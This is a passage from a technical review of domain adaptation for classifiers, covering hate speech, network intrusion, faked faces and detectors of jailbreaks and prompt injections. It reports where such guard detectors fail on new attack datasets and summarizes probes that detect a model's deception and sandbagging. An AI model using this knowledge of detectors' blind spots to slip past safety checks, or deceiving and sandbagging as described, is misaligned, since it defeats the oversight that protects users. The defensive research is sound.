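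Some recent work uses pretrained features as a target for alignment. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) trains a smaller network to produce features similar to DINOv2's for both source and target images. The two domains move closer together because both imitate the same model, without a domain classifier that forces their overall distributions to match. In principle this avoids the penalty for label shift, since each image has its own DINOv2 features to match, however common its class is. The paper reports that rare classes became easier to separate in both domains, which were two collections of street scenes.

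## What happened when it was tried on hate speech, network attacks and faked faces?

Social networks, network operators and makers of face recognition systems had to detect changing attacks long before companies built guard models. On hate speech, adversarial alignment usually did worse than simpler ways of using the same unlabelled posts. It did better at detecting faked faces, especially when researchers aligned only the genuine faces. Work on network attacks also supports treating normal and malicious examples differently, but it used a different training method.

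### Moving between collections of abusive tweets

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Cross-corpora Abusive Language Detection* (Bose, Illina and Fohr, 2021) tested two adversarial methods on three collections of tweets. Most abuse in the Davidson collection is openly profane. Waseem contains mostly subtle sexism, and HatEval contains attacks on women and immigrants. Each collection served as the labelled source with each of the other two as the unlabelled target, giving six pairs.

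One of the adversarial methods, HATN, uses DANN's gradient reversal layer. The other, AAD, trains in stages like ADDA and starts from BERT, a language model that learned by predicting hidden words. The baseline was HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further in the same way on abusive Reddit comments. A simpler adaptation method trained HateBERT to predict hidden words in the unlabelled target tweets before training it on the source labels.

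The table shows macro-F1 in percent. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the scores of the abusive and harmless classes.

| Source → target | Abusive share | No adaptation | Hidden words in target | HATN | AAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval → Waseem | 42% → 27% | 66.4 | 68.0 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| Waseem → HatEval | 27% → 42% | 57.8 | 56.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
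| Davidson → Waseem | 83% → 27% | 67.5 | 66.7 | 57.5 | 41.5 |
| Waseem → Davidson | 27% → 83% | 60.1 | 67.1 | 28.0 | 35.6 |
| HatEval → Davidson | 42% → 83% | 63.8 | 67.8 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Davidson → HatEval | 83% → 42% | 51.3 | 51.4 | 50.3 | 50.4 |
| Average | | 61.2 | 62.9 | 51.4 | 49.8 |

Both adversarial methods, AAD and HATN, scored below the baseline on every pair. Part of the gap comes from the starting models, because AAD began with ordinary BERT and HATN with word vectors from Wikipedia. Bose and colleagues tested the effect of a different starting model on PERL, an adaptation method without a domain classifier. Its average score rose from 56.8 to 60.8 when it started from HateBERT and updated all its layers. A gain of that size would still have left HATN and AAD below the baseline.

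Label shift probably explains much of the rest. AAD lost about 25 points on the two dataset pairs whose shares of abusive posts differ most, and about 4 points on average on the others. If a classifier trained on Waseem flagged 27% of Davidson, matching the abusive share of Waseem, its macro-F1 could not exceed 43, even if every flag were correct. HATN and AAD both scored below this limit. The unadapted classifier scored 60.1, so it must have flagged more than 27%.

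For transfer from HatEval to Davidson, the paper also reports that the two adversarial methods, AAD and HATN, found 1,105 and 1,393 of about 2,060 abusive tweets, respectively. By these counts, AAD flagged about 46% of all Davidson tweets, which is close to the abusive share of HatEval (42%) and far from that of Davidson (83%). We would expect this if the features match across the two collections.

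Bose and colleagues blame alignment that ignores the classes. When they plotted the features for this pair in two dimensions, AAD had brought the two collections close together, but the line that separated abusive from harmless tweets in the source did not separate them in the target.

### Penalizing words and generating examples

A domain classifier can also help a developer find the words that mislead a hate speech classifier. Bose, Aletras and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Classification-based Source-specific Term Penalization for Domain Adaptation in Hate-speech Detection*, used one in this way:

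1. Train a simple domain classifier on word counts, and list the words that best identify the source.
2. Let BERT predict hidden words in the unlabelled target posts, then train it on the source labels.
3. After each pass through the data, measure how much each word contributes to BERT's predictions. Select the listed words that also contribute strongly to either class.
4. In the next pass, penalize BERT for relying on the selected words.

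If $a(t)$ is the contribution of word $t$ and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, the training loss is

$$L = L_y + c\sum_t a(t)^2,$$

where the sum covers the selected words. In Waseem, for example, "football" and "commentary" often occur in hateful tweets because many of these tweets mock women who work in sports. A classifier that relies on such words does badly on abuse of immigrants. DANN would try to hide every difference that identifies the source, whereas this method penalizes only words that also affect the label. A developer can read the list and see what the method has removed.

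The researchers tested it on six pairs drawn from HatEval, Waseem and Vidgen, a collection with a wider variety of hateful posts:

| Method | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT with hidden-word training on the target | 58.1 |
| The same, with source-specific words penalized | 60.5 |
| The same, with words from fixed lists penalized | 59.9 |
| The same, with all words penalized whose frequency differs significantly | 57.9 |
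| AAD | 55.2 |
| HATN | 54.0 |

Penalizing every word whose frequency differs between the domains gave no improvement, so selecting words by their effect on the label seems to matter. AAD again scored below the baseline on average, but it had the best score of any method from Waseem to Vidgen (53.0, compared with 43.5 for the baseline), even though the hateful share rises from 27% to 54%. Label shift therefore doesn't predict the result for every pair. All these scores are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used a small labelled target sample to choose models and settings.

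In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Hate Speech Detection Using a Data Augmentation Approach*, Sarwar and Murdock (2021) generated new training examples instead. They trained a tagger on hateful source posts to mark offensive words and the names of the groups attacked, then ran it on a sample of unlabelled target posts to collect the target's vocabulary. They also used the tagger to turn 800,000 negative tweets into templates, and filled the gaps in those most similar to the target posts with target words. In their harmless example, "I hate Sundays – they are so dull" becomes "I hate bananas – they are so yucky".

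A template with at least two gaps produced an example labelled as hate, and one with fewer gaps produced a harmless example. The source combined hateful and harmless tweets from Waseem with hateful tweets from Davidson. The table compares the AUC of this approach with ACAN, an adversarial method that tries to keep target features away from the boundary between the classes. All three classifiers used similar word vectors:

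| Target | No adaptation | ACAN | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HatEval | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.729 |
| Posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | 0.514 | 0.651 | 0.660 |
| Facebook and Twitter posts that mix English and Hindi | 0.510 | 0.548 | 0.533 |

Here adversarial training beat no adaptation on all three targets, although ACAN's architecture also differs from the baseline's. Training on generated examples did better than adversarial training on two of them. But on the Stormfront posts, BERT reached 0.758 without adaptation, so a better pretrained model helped more than either method.

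Sarwar and Murdock also report that recall rose by as much as 278%, from 22.5% to 84.5% for one classifier on posts that mix English and Hindi. But that classifier also flagged 82% of harmless posts, and its AUC stayed near 0.51, so the higher recall came mostly from flagging more posts of every kind. When Bose and colleagues tried the augmentation with BERT in 2022, the average score was 55.4, below the baseline of 58.1. They found that many of the generated sentences made no sense.

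### When datasets define abuse differently

Annotators labeled each tweet in the Davidson collection as hate speech, offensive language or neither. Bose and colleagues (2021) count both hate speech and offensive language as abuse, which makes 83% of the collection abusive. Sarwar and Murdock list 4,993 of the 24,783 tweets (20%) as hate speech in their table, but write in their text that annotators coded only 5% as hate speech.

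Switching from the 83% definition to the 20% one would change at least 63% of the labels without changing the tweets, which is a pure concept shift. Alignment can't help, because the features already match.

Differences between datasets are usually subtler. Under the Waseem guidelines, a tweet is hate speech if it defends sexism or xenophobia, while the Stormfront annotators looked for a deliberate attack on a specific group. A post that defends sexism without attacking anyone might be labeled hate speech in the first dataset but not in the second. A developer would have to read the guidelines or label some target examples to notice this.

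A change in the target of the abuse may be easier to handle. In *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz trained classifiers on some topics of hate speech and tested them on another. In English, these performed on average 96% as well as a classifier trained on the test topic, and in Turkish 92% as well. Hate speech about gender and religion transferred best to other topics, and hate speech about sports worst. By contrast, in the 2021 experiments by Bose and colleagues, HateBERT scored 93.8 on Davidson when trained on it, but no more than 63.8 when trained on another collection. Differences in how researchers defined hate speech and collected the tweets may account for part of that drop.

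Some evidence also suggests that adaptation helps when abuse targets new groups. Ludwig, Dolos and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalization of Hate Speech Detection Systems to Novel Target Groups*, used domain adaptation to raise F1 by 5.8% to 10.7% relative to their baselines. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness*, trained filters adversarially so that a second network could not predict from a post's features which group the post attacks. On two datasets, they report good results for groups absent from training. Their adversary has a narrower task than DANN's domain classifier because it detects only the group under attack, not every difference between two datasets.

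### Network attacks that are new in kind

A network intrusion detector classifies traffic records as benign or malicious. The data can shift when the detector is installed on another network, where familiar attacks occur among different ordinary traffic, or when a new kind of attack appears. Unlabelled traffic from another network is easy to collect. A new kind of attack is harder for adversarial alignment because the source data contains no attacks of that kind, so alignment may match the new attack to benign traffic.

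In *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021) tested how well detectors recognize new kinds of network attack. They removed one class of attack from the training data, measured how much of it the detector still flagged, and repeated this for each class with two standard types of classifier. They did not use a domain classifier. The detectors recognized most of the missing classes fairly well but failed on some. The features of the attacks they missed were clearly further from those of the other attacks, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. A detector can therefore have a high average detection rate and still miss almost every attack of one class.

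A recent method tries to avoid relying on what known attacks have in common. Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, trained a network to place benign traffic close together in the feature space and away from known attacks. If $\mu_0$ is the centre of the benign features and $\mu_1$ the centre of the attack features, the loss for a benign record with features $z$ is, in its basic form,

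$$\kappa_0\, d(z,\mu_0) - \kappa_1\, d(z,\mu_1),$$

where $d$ is a distance based on the angle between two vectors and the constants $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_1$ weight the two parts. The loss pulls benign records towards their own centre and pushes them away from the attacks. It does not require the attacks to form a compact group of their own. In use, the detector scores a record by its distance from the benign centre, so a new attack doesn't have to resemble an old one for the detector to flag it.

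On the Lycos2017 dataset, this method raised the AUC over earlier models by 0.061 for unseen kinds of attack, but by less than 0.0001 for known attacks. These results come from a single dataset, so they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on another network. Unlike DANN, the method has no domain classifier and does not use unlabelled target data.

### Aligning several datasets of faked faces

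A thief can try to unlock a phone by showing its camera a printed photograph or an on-screen video of the owner. Detectors of such fakes often work well on their training dataset but badly on datasets with different cameras, lighting or paper.

Researchers usually train a detector on three of four public datasets (OULU-NPU, CASIA, Idiap and MSU) and test it on the fourth. This is domain generalisation, because training uses none of the fourth dataset's images. All four datasets contain printed photographs and replayed videos, so the test mostly involves familiar kinds of attack in new recordings. Photographs with holes cut in them are an exception, as they occur only in CASIA. Researchers have since collected other kinds of fake, and *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a dataset for testing how well detectors generalise to nylon masks.

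Shao, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, aligned the three training datasets with a separate domain classifier for each. They first trained three feature extractors $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, one per dataset, and froze them. A shared extractor $G$ then learned from the images of all three datasets, while each domain classifier $D_i$ tried to distinguish its features from those of $M_i$:

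$$\min_G \max_{D_1,D_2,D_3} \sum_{i=1}^{3}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}[\ln D_i(G(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}[\ln(1-D_i(M_i(x_i)))]\Big).$$

Here $x$ is an image from any training dataset and $x_i$ is an image from dataset $i$. To defeat all three classifiers at once, $G$ has to produce features that resemble those of every frozen extractor. Shao and colleagues expected such features to depend less on details specific to one dataset, such as the visible edge of a screen.

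The method also uses two other losses. A triplet loss brings images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. A depth loss trains the network to estimate the shape of a face, because a real face has depth while a face shown on paper or a screen is flat.

Researchers in this field report the half total error rate, which is the average of the share of fakes that the detector accepts and the share of genuine faces that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the four tests, the full method had an error rate of 23.1%. Without the domain classifiers it was 29.1%, without the triplet loss 29.0%, and without the depth loss 37.8%. The domain classifiers clearly helped, but the depth loss, which draws on the physical difference between faces and flat pictures, helped more. Much of the domain classifiers' benefit came from the test on Idiap, where removing them raised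 the error from 22.2% to 36.5%. In the other three tests, removing them raised the error by 2 to 4 points.

### Aligning only the genuine faces

In *Single-Side Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that genuine faces should be easier to align across datasets than fakes. Every dataset of genuine faces shows real people in front of a camera, whereas fakes differ in material, screen and method. If the extractor must produce similar features for a printed photograph and a video on a tablet, it may have to discard the traces that reveal each as fake.

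Their method therefore gives the domain classifier only genuine faces. In the notation used for DANN, the objective becomes

$$E = \bar L_y^{\text{all}} - \lambda\,\bar L_d^{\text{genuine}}.$$

The label classifier still learns from both classes in all three datasets, and the method uses the same gradient reversal layer and schedule for $\lambda$ as DANN. It also adds a triplet loss that treats all genuine faces as one category and the fakes from each dataset as a separate category. This loss pulls the genuine faces together and pushes the three groups of fakes away from them and from one another. The method also rescales the features and the classifier's weights to a fixed length, so that image quality has less influence on the result.

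Jia and colleagues tested the method with two feature extractors: one based on Shao and colleagues' network, and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For comparison, they also aligned both classes, using a second domain classifier for the fakes and an ordinary triplet loss with two categories. The table shows half total error rates averaged over the four tests:

| Version | Shao and colleagues' network | ResNet-18 |
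|---|---|---|
| Full method, genuine faces aligned | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Both classes aligned | 23.1% | 12.9% |
| No domain classifier | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| No triplet loss | 24.3% | 15.1% |
| No rescaling | 25.8% | 12.9% |

Aligning only the genuine faces, rather than both classes, lowered the error by 2.3 points with one extractor and 1.6 with the other. The full method also did better in each of the eight individual comparisons. But the triplet loss changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much of this gain comes from the domain classifier. Even the version without a domain classifier pulls genuine faces from different datasets together through its triplet loss. Changing the extractor made a larger difference than either choice, cutting the error of the full method by 9.5 points.

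The method also had a lower error than Shao and colleagues' method when trained on only two datasets, MSU and Idiap. Its error was 31.9% on CASIA, compared with 41.0% for theirs, and 36.0% on OULU-NPU, compared with 39.4%. *Adversarial learning and decomposition-based domain generalization for face anti-spoofing* likewise groups genuine faces together and spreads out the fakes of each dataset.

This asymmetry also suits attack detection under label shift, when fakes are more common in one domain than in another. If the features of genuine faces have the same distribution in both domains, a detector with a fixed threshold has the same false positive rate in both. Aligning whole datasets would instead force the detector to flag the same share of each. One-sided alignment doesn't guarantee anything about recall, though, because a new fake can still have features that resemble those of a genuine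 face.

A safety team could try to align harmless prompts in the same way, but Jia and colleagues had labels for all three training datasets, and real traffic is unlabeled. If only 1% of traffic were attacks, the team could treat all of it as harmless and align it with the harmless training prompts. But if the features then matched exactly, the guard would flag the same share of traffic as of harmless training prompts. A guard that flagged none of those prompts would therefore let every attack through.

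Training would put only weak pressure on the extractor to hide the attacks, because a domain classifier could reach an accuracy of only 50.5% even if the guard kept every attack separate and matched all the harmless prompts. Before aligning the traffic, the team could also remove the prompts that its existing guard flags. Fewer attacks would remain, but they would be the ones the guard already misses.

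## Does it improve detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections?

Only one published study appears to have tested DANN on detectors of jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in an email, web page or other material that a language model processes for its user. DANN changed the detectors' overall accuracy by less than half a point. But DANN had no unlabelled prompts from the test datasets to train on, so the study doesn't show whether it could adapt a detector to a company's own traffic.

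### Probes that recognize their datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets into a set of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin works for the security company Zenity, and the paper appeared at an ICLR workshop on AI agents. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections hidden in emails, code, tables and the output of software tools. The harmless ones include Enron emails and instructions from chatbot training sets.

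The detectors are linear probes. For the main experiments, each probe takes the activation vector of Llama-3.1-8B at its last layer, for the last token of the user's message. Fomin merged two password datasets and then ran a held-out-dataset test on the remaining 17: train a probe on 16 datasets, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for every dataset. Ordinary cross-validation instead splits each dataset between training and testing. The table shows the AUC under both procedures, with the gap in points as Fomin reports it:

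| Language model | Cross-validation | Held-out datasets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(Subtracting the figures in the last row gives 16.9 instead of 16.5.)

A probe can do well in cross-validation by learning to recognize each dataset. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so recognizing the dataset is enough to label their prompts correctly. These eleven supply 61% of all prompts. But Fomin also found large drops in accuracy on some mixed datasets. On jayavibhav, half of which is malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On another mixed dataset, safeguard, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

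The results also depend on the language model. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in tool outputs, without having trained on it. With activations from Qwen-3.5-2B, it caught none.

Part of the gap may arise because Fomin calculated the AUC by ranking prompts from all 17 datasets together, although a different probe scored each dataset. If one probe generally gives higher scores than another, the combined AUC falls even if both rank their own prompts well. The best thresholds for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so the probes' scales probably did differ.

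A detector with an AUC of 0.912 can also miss most attacks when its false positive rate is kept low. When Fomin set the threshold to flag 0.4% of harmless prompts, the probe caught about 20% of jailbreaks and 21% of injections in emails, code and tables. PromptGuard 2, a small detector from Meta, caught 49% and 37% at the same false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 3%, the probe caught 56% and 60%, compared with 29% and 27% for Llama Guard. Llama Guard was much better at detecting plain harmful requests, catching 97% compared with the probe's 64%.

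Transfer is worse when the training data come from a single dataset. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee (2026) trained logistic regression on the last-layer activations of five language models, using one of four injection datasets at a time. The average AUC was 0.94 on new examples from the same dataset and 0.58 on the other three. Fomin trained probes on 16 datasets, which may explain much of the difference between 0.58 and Fomin's AUC of 0.912, although the two studies use different data and calculate AUC differently.

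Kawasaki and Lee did better with a more limited set of features. For each attention head (a part of the network that decides how much weight to give each earlier token), they calculated

$$\text{focus} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)},$$

where $A(I)$ is the attention on the user's instruction and $A(D)$ the attention on the data that may contain an injection. A linear classifier on these scores had an average AUC of 0.79 across datasets. When they let the classifier model correlations between heads in one experiment, it did better on the training dataset but much worse on two of the three others.

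They also found that the same feature can mean different things in different datasets. In a test with Qwen2-1.5B, on two datasets, attacks drew attention away from the user's instruction in nearly all the attention heads that mattered. On AgentDojo, which simulates agents that use banking and messaging tools, 41.7% of heads focused more on the instruction under attack. Matching the overall distribution of a head's focus scores across datasets can't correct this, because the same change in score would still point to an attack in one dataset and a harmless prompt in another. The AgentDojo sample has only 51 examples, so the exact share is uncertain.

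By contrast, *AlignSentinel* (2026), which also uses attention, reports strong transfer between two groups of topics, for example from coding and shopping to messaging and social media. Both groups come from the paper's own benchmark, so they probably share a format, which makes this an easier test than a new dataset. But the paper also reports good results on IHEval, a separate benchmark with much simpler system prompts.

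### DANN and six other repairs

Fomin tried seven ways to make the probes rely less on individual datasets. For DANN, the domain classifier had to guess which dataset a prompt came from. The language model itself stayed fixed, so DANN could only learn a new way to transform its activations. The table shows how each repair changed overall accuracy on held-out datasets, in points:

| Repair | What it does | Change |
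|---|---|---|
| DANN | Penalizes features that reveal the dataset | +0.4 |
| Projection | Removes 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | Gives each dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Square-root weights | Makes a milder correction for dataset size | −0.5 |
| Category weights | Balances the kinds of attack instead of the datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances harmful and harmless prompts, within each dataset or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
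| Zeroing unstable features | Removes features whose influence depends on one dataset | +0.7 |

DANN's small average effect combines large changes in opposite directions. Accuracy rose by 13 points on BIPIA, which contains injections in emails, code and tables, and fell by 9 points on Mosscap, which contains attempts to extract a password. If the overall figure counts every prompt equally, DANN classified about 420 more prompts correctly. It gained 1,950 correct answers on BIPIA and lost 910 on Mosscap, a net gain of 1,040, so accuracy on the other 15 datasets must have fallen slightly on average.

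Even the gain on BIPIA may not mean that the probe got better at recognizing injections. Attacks make up 95% of BIPIA, so a probe that flagged everything would be 95% accurate. The original probe was only 63% accurate at the standard threshold of 0.5, and its best threshold on this dataset was 0.01. A change in training that merely raised its scores would therefore have improved its accuracy.

The results also varied between random seeds (the starting points for training). Fomin found no DANN settings that both improved overall accuracy and gave stable results, but did not search exhaustively and does not claim that none exist.

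Reweighting probably failed for a different reason. It gives small datasets more influence on the probe, but the probe can still rely on features that identify which dataset a prompt came from. Under inverse-frequency weights, the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench count as much in total as the 15,000 prompts in BIPIA, so each AdvBench prompt has about 29 times the weight of a BIPIA prompt.

The largest gain came from zeroing unstable features, which Fomin tested only on Gemma-3-27B. This method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature represents one concept. Let $w_j$ be the probe's coefficient for feature $j$ after training on all datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its coefficient after training without dataset $i$. The feature's retention is

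$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means the coefficient doesn't depend much on any single dataset. One feature in the Llama probe kept only 3% of its coefficient without the jayavibhav dataset. Fomin treated features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. They made up 22 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients for Gemma and 14 of 50 for Llama.

Zeroing the 22 features raised Gemma's accuracy by 0.7 points. Removing the 14 features from the Llama probe lowered its AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features provided the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

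### Accuracy and AUC are different yardsticks

Fomin concludes that no repair closes the 8.4-point gap, but that gap is in AUC, and the changes in the table appear to be in accuracy. The appendix doesn't name the measure, but it includes changes for datasets that contain only attacks, where AUC is undefined.

The gap is larger in accuracy. On the six datasets that come with their own test sets, accuracy was on average 14 points higher when the probe had trained on the same dataset. A gain of 0.4 points is even smaller relative to that gap, so the mismatch doesn't make DANN look worse than it is.

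DANN's effect on the AUC remains unknown. Accuracy depends on the threshold, and 0.5 was a poor choice. The probe's F1 score on all held-out predictions was 0.793 at that threshold and 0.848 at 0.01. DANN could have improved the ranking of prompts without improving accuracy at 0.5, or the reverse.

### Can dataset identity be separated from harmfulness?

The projection experiment tested whether a developer can remove dataset identity from the activations without losing information about attacks. Fomin did this in three steps:

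1. Train a linear classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from.
2. Find the 16 main directions in its weights. With 17 datasets, 16 directions are enough to hold everything the classifier uses, because only the differences between its 17 scores affect the answer.
3. Remove these directions from every activation vector, and use what remains to detect attacks.

If the columns of $V$ are the 16 directions, with length 1 and perpendicular to one another, the last step replaces an activation vector $x$ with

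$$x' = x - VV^\top x.$$

A similar classifier had correctly identified the source of 89% of prompts from among 18 datasets. After the projection, overall accuracy at detecting attacks in held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions lowered it by an average of only 0.02 points over ten attempts. The activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, so removing 16 has little effect unless the detector relies on them.

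The removed directions also contained 9.2% of the safety probe's weight, compared with 0.4% for random directions. Fomin concludes that the signals for dataset identity and harmfulness partly overlap, but notes that this doesn't prove a causal link.

As with DANN, the effect varied between datasets. Projection raised the probe's detection rate by 21.4 percentage points on the email injections in LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 points on the attacks in InjecAgent. Some dataset-specific directions had evidently hurt detection on LLMail, while others had helped on InjecAgent. A developer without target labels couldn't tell in advance whether projection would help or hurt on a new kind of attack.

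The overlap may also come from the choice of datasets. AdvBench contains only harmful requests and Dolly only harmless instructions, so a classifier can tell them apart by harmfulness. Some of the directions that identify the dataset will then also identify attacks, even if the language model represents writing style and harmfulness separately. A fairer test would be to learn the dataset directions within each class, for example by training the classifier to distinguish only the harmless prompts of different datasets.

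The same problem affects DANN. AdvBench and Dolly are an extreme case of label shift, so a perfectly aligned probe would do no better than chance on the pair. DANN can leave the probe useful only if it fails to align the two datasets. The work on faked faces suggests aligning just the harmless examples, which would avoid this conflict, but Fomin's seven repairs don't include that approach.

Another approach keeps the directions that seem likely to transfer, instead of removing those that identify a dataset. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with probes that detect deception in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes on conversations in which the model played a deceptive or honest role, then tested them on new situations, including ones in which the model reports on its insider trading or deliberately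 performs below its ability (sandbagging).

They used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. Then they compared several ways to choose among these:

| Directions available to the probe | AUC, insider trading report | AUC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
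| Directions chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| 100 directions, probe trained on target labels | 0.936 | 0.869 |

To choose the directions for the second row, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight training examples that scored highest on each direction and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated how well it would generalize. They kept the directions that received the highest rating in two separate runs. This method used no target data and closed 78% of the gap to the third row for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

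The third row is an upper limit because labelled target examples determined which 8 to 15 directions its probes could use. The probes still learned their weights from the source, which shows that source-trained probes can transfer well if they use the right directions. Choosing the directions with the largest weights in the source probe gave no real improvement over using all activations, so the directions that help most on the source aren't the ones that transfer.

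These experiments cover one language model and one source dataset. On a third target, where the model is asked to confirm its insider trading, ordinary transfer was already good and most of the methods did about equally well.

### Tests with unlabelled target data

Fomin trained DANN on 16 labelled datasets, without any prompts from the held-out dataset. This setting is called domain generalisation, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that DANN did slightly worse on images than ordinary training.

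As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested adversarial alignment on a jailbreak or prompt-injection detector using unlabelled prompts from the target domain. The closest precedent is OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier, which was adapted to unlabelled production traffic but classified content such as hate and violence.

Researchers could run such a test on Fomin's datasets with little extra work by giving DANN the held-out prompts without their labels. But most of the 17 cases would involve extreme label shift. For example, with Dolly held out, 52% of the training prompts are attacks, but none of the target prompts are. Only four datasets (deepset, jayavibhav, qualifire and safeguard) contain between 30% and 50% attacks, which is close enough to the share in the training data to test plain DANN fairly.

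Several related studies use unlabelled data or the term "domain adaptation" in other ways. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025) trains safety classifiers on labelled and unlabelled data, but semi-supervised learning normally assumes that both come from the same distribution. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses "domain adaptation" to mean fitting a detector called GradSafe-Adapt on ToxicChat's official training split, which is labelled. Piet and colleagues used unlabelled traffic from the target, but they retrained their detector on its own predictions instead of aligning features.

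The study closest to the missing test does not use adversarial training. In *Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation*, Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues (2025) set out to detect jailbreaks of cars, boats and four-legged robots controlled by a language model. An instruction that is harmless in a chat can be dangerous when a robot carries it out, and there are few recorded attacks on robots to learn from. Their source data were 28,000 general jailbreaks and several thousand harmless questions about photographs. They used only harmless examples from each robot's domain.

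Their method, J-DAPT, turns the text and camera images into vectors and combines them with an attention layer. It then adapts the source in two ways. A domain classifier estimates how much each source example resembles the robot data, and examples with a closer resemblance count more in training. Unlike in DANN, no feature extractor tries to defeat this classifier. The other step, correlation alignment (CORAL), changes the source vectors so that their covariance matrix $C_S$ becomes that of the target, $C_T$:

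$$x' = C_T^{1/2}\, C_S^{-1/2}\, x.$$

CORAL matches only the spread of the features and the correlations between them, which is a much weaker requirement than DANN's. If there were only one feature, with a standard deviation of 4 in the source and 2 in the target, CORAL would halve the source values.

Without adaptation, a classifier that used only the text was 56% accurate for cars, 73% for boats and 57% for the four-legged robot, compared with 50% for guessing. The full method stopped 98.85% of attacks on average. Adaptation without the attention layer gave only modest gains for most of the models that Marchiori and colleagues used to produce the vectors.

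The near-perfect result has several weaknesses. Language models wrote all the unsafe test instructions, while people wrote many of the safe ones for the cars, so the detector might partly have learned to recognize generated text. Marchiori and colleagues also don't report results for the simplest alternative, adding the robot data to the training set as safe examples. Larger general models needed no adaptation in the car test. Gemma 3 with 12 or 27 billion parameters made no mistakes when asked directly, but took 10 to 17 seconds when given all the video frames. J-DAPT took about 0.08 seconds, so its main advantage over these models was speed.

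With BLIP, one of the models that produce the vectors, J-DAPT's accuracy for cars was 0%. It separated the classes perfectly but swapped their labels, much as in the example by Zhao and colleagues. Marchiori and colleagues point out that flipping the predictions would give perfect accuracy. A developer would first have to notice the swap, which would be easy in this case because all the robot data used for adaptation are known to be safe, and a swapped detector would flag them. A safety team could run the same check on a small sample of traffic it has confirmed to be harmless.

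### A shift in language, length and subject

A 2026 competition shows how much a safety classifier's performance can drop when the target data differ greatly from the source data. PAN, a series of shared tasks on text analysis, asked teams to decide whether the reasoning an AI model wrote in response to a prompt, rather than the prompt itself, was safe. The reasoning traces used for training were in one language and averaged 40 to 56 steps, while the test traces were in more than 15 languages and had about five steps.

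Condrey (2026), in *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, reports macro-F1 scores for several systems on held-out training data and on the test:

| System | Held-out training data | Test |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) on 28 text features | 0.502 | 0.362 |
| Logistic regression on word frequencies | 0.793 | 0.500 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, fine-tuned | 0.834 | 0.448 |
| Five language models, given instructions only | – | 0.551 |
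| Harmful query without a refusal | – | 0.640 |
| Several of these signals combined | – | 0.660 |

All three trained classifiers scored 0.5 or less on the test. The classifier that did worst on the held-out training data also did worst on the test, and only the other two switched ranks, so Condrey overstates the pattern in describing the two sets of scores as inversely related.

The system in the fifth row called a reasoning trace unsafe if the user's query was harmful and the trace contained no refusal. A language model judged the query, and a list of more than 100 text patterns in 22 languages detected refusals. This worked better than the trained classifiers because refusals and harmful queries are recognizable in traces of any length, but it misses dangerous answers to queries that look harmless. The winning team scored 0.75.

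Condrey also entered a task on distinguishing human-written from AI-written solutions. He compared how often each feature occurs in the training and test texts, which requires no labels from the target domain. One feature was the heading "Final Answer", which appeared in 93.6% of one group of training texts but in none of the test texts, so it could not help classify them. Condrey removed five such features and added seven that measure vocabulary and occur in every text. The new features raised the F1 score by 0.172 on held-out training data but by only 0.009 on the test set, so features that occur throughout both domains may still not separate the classes in the target.

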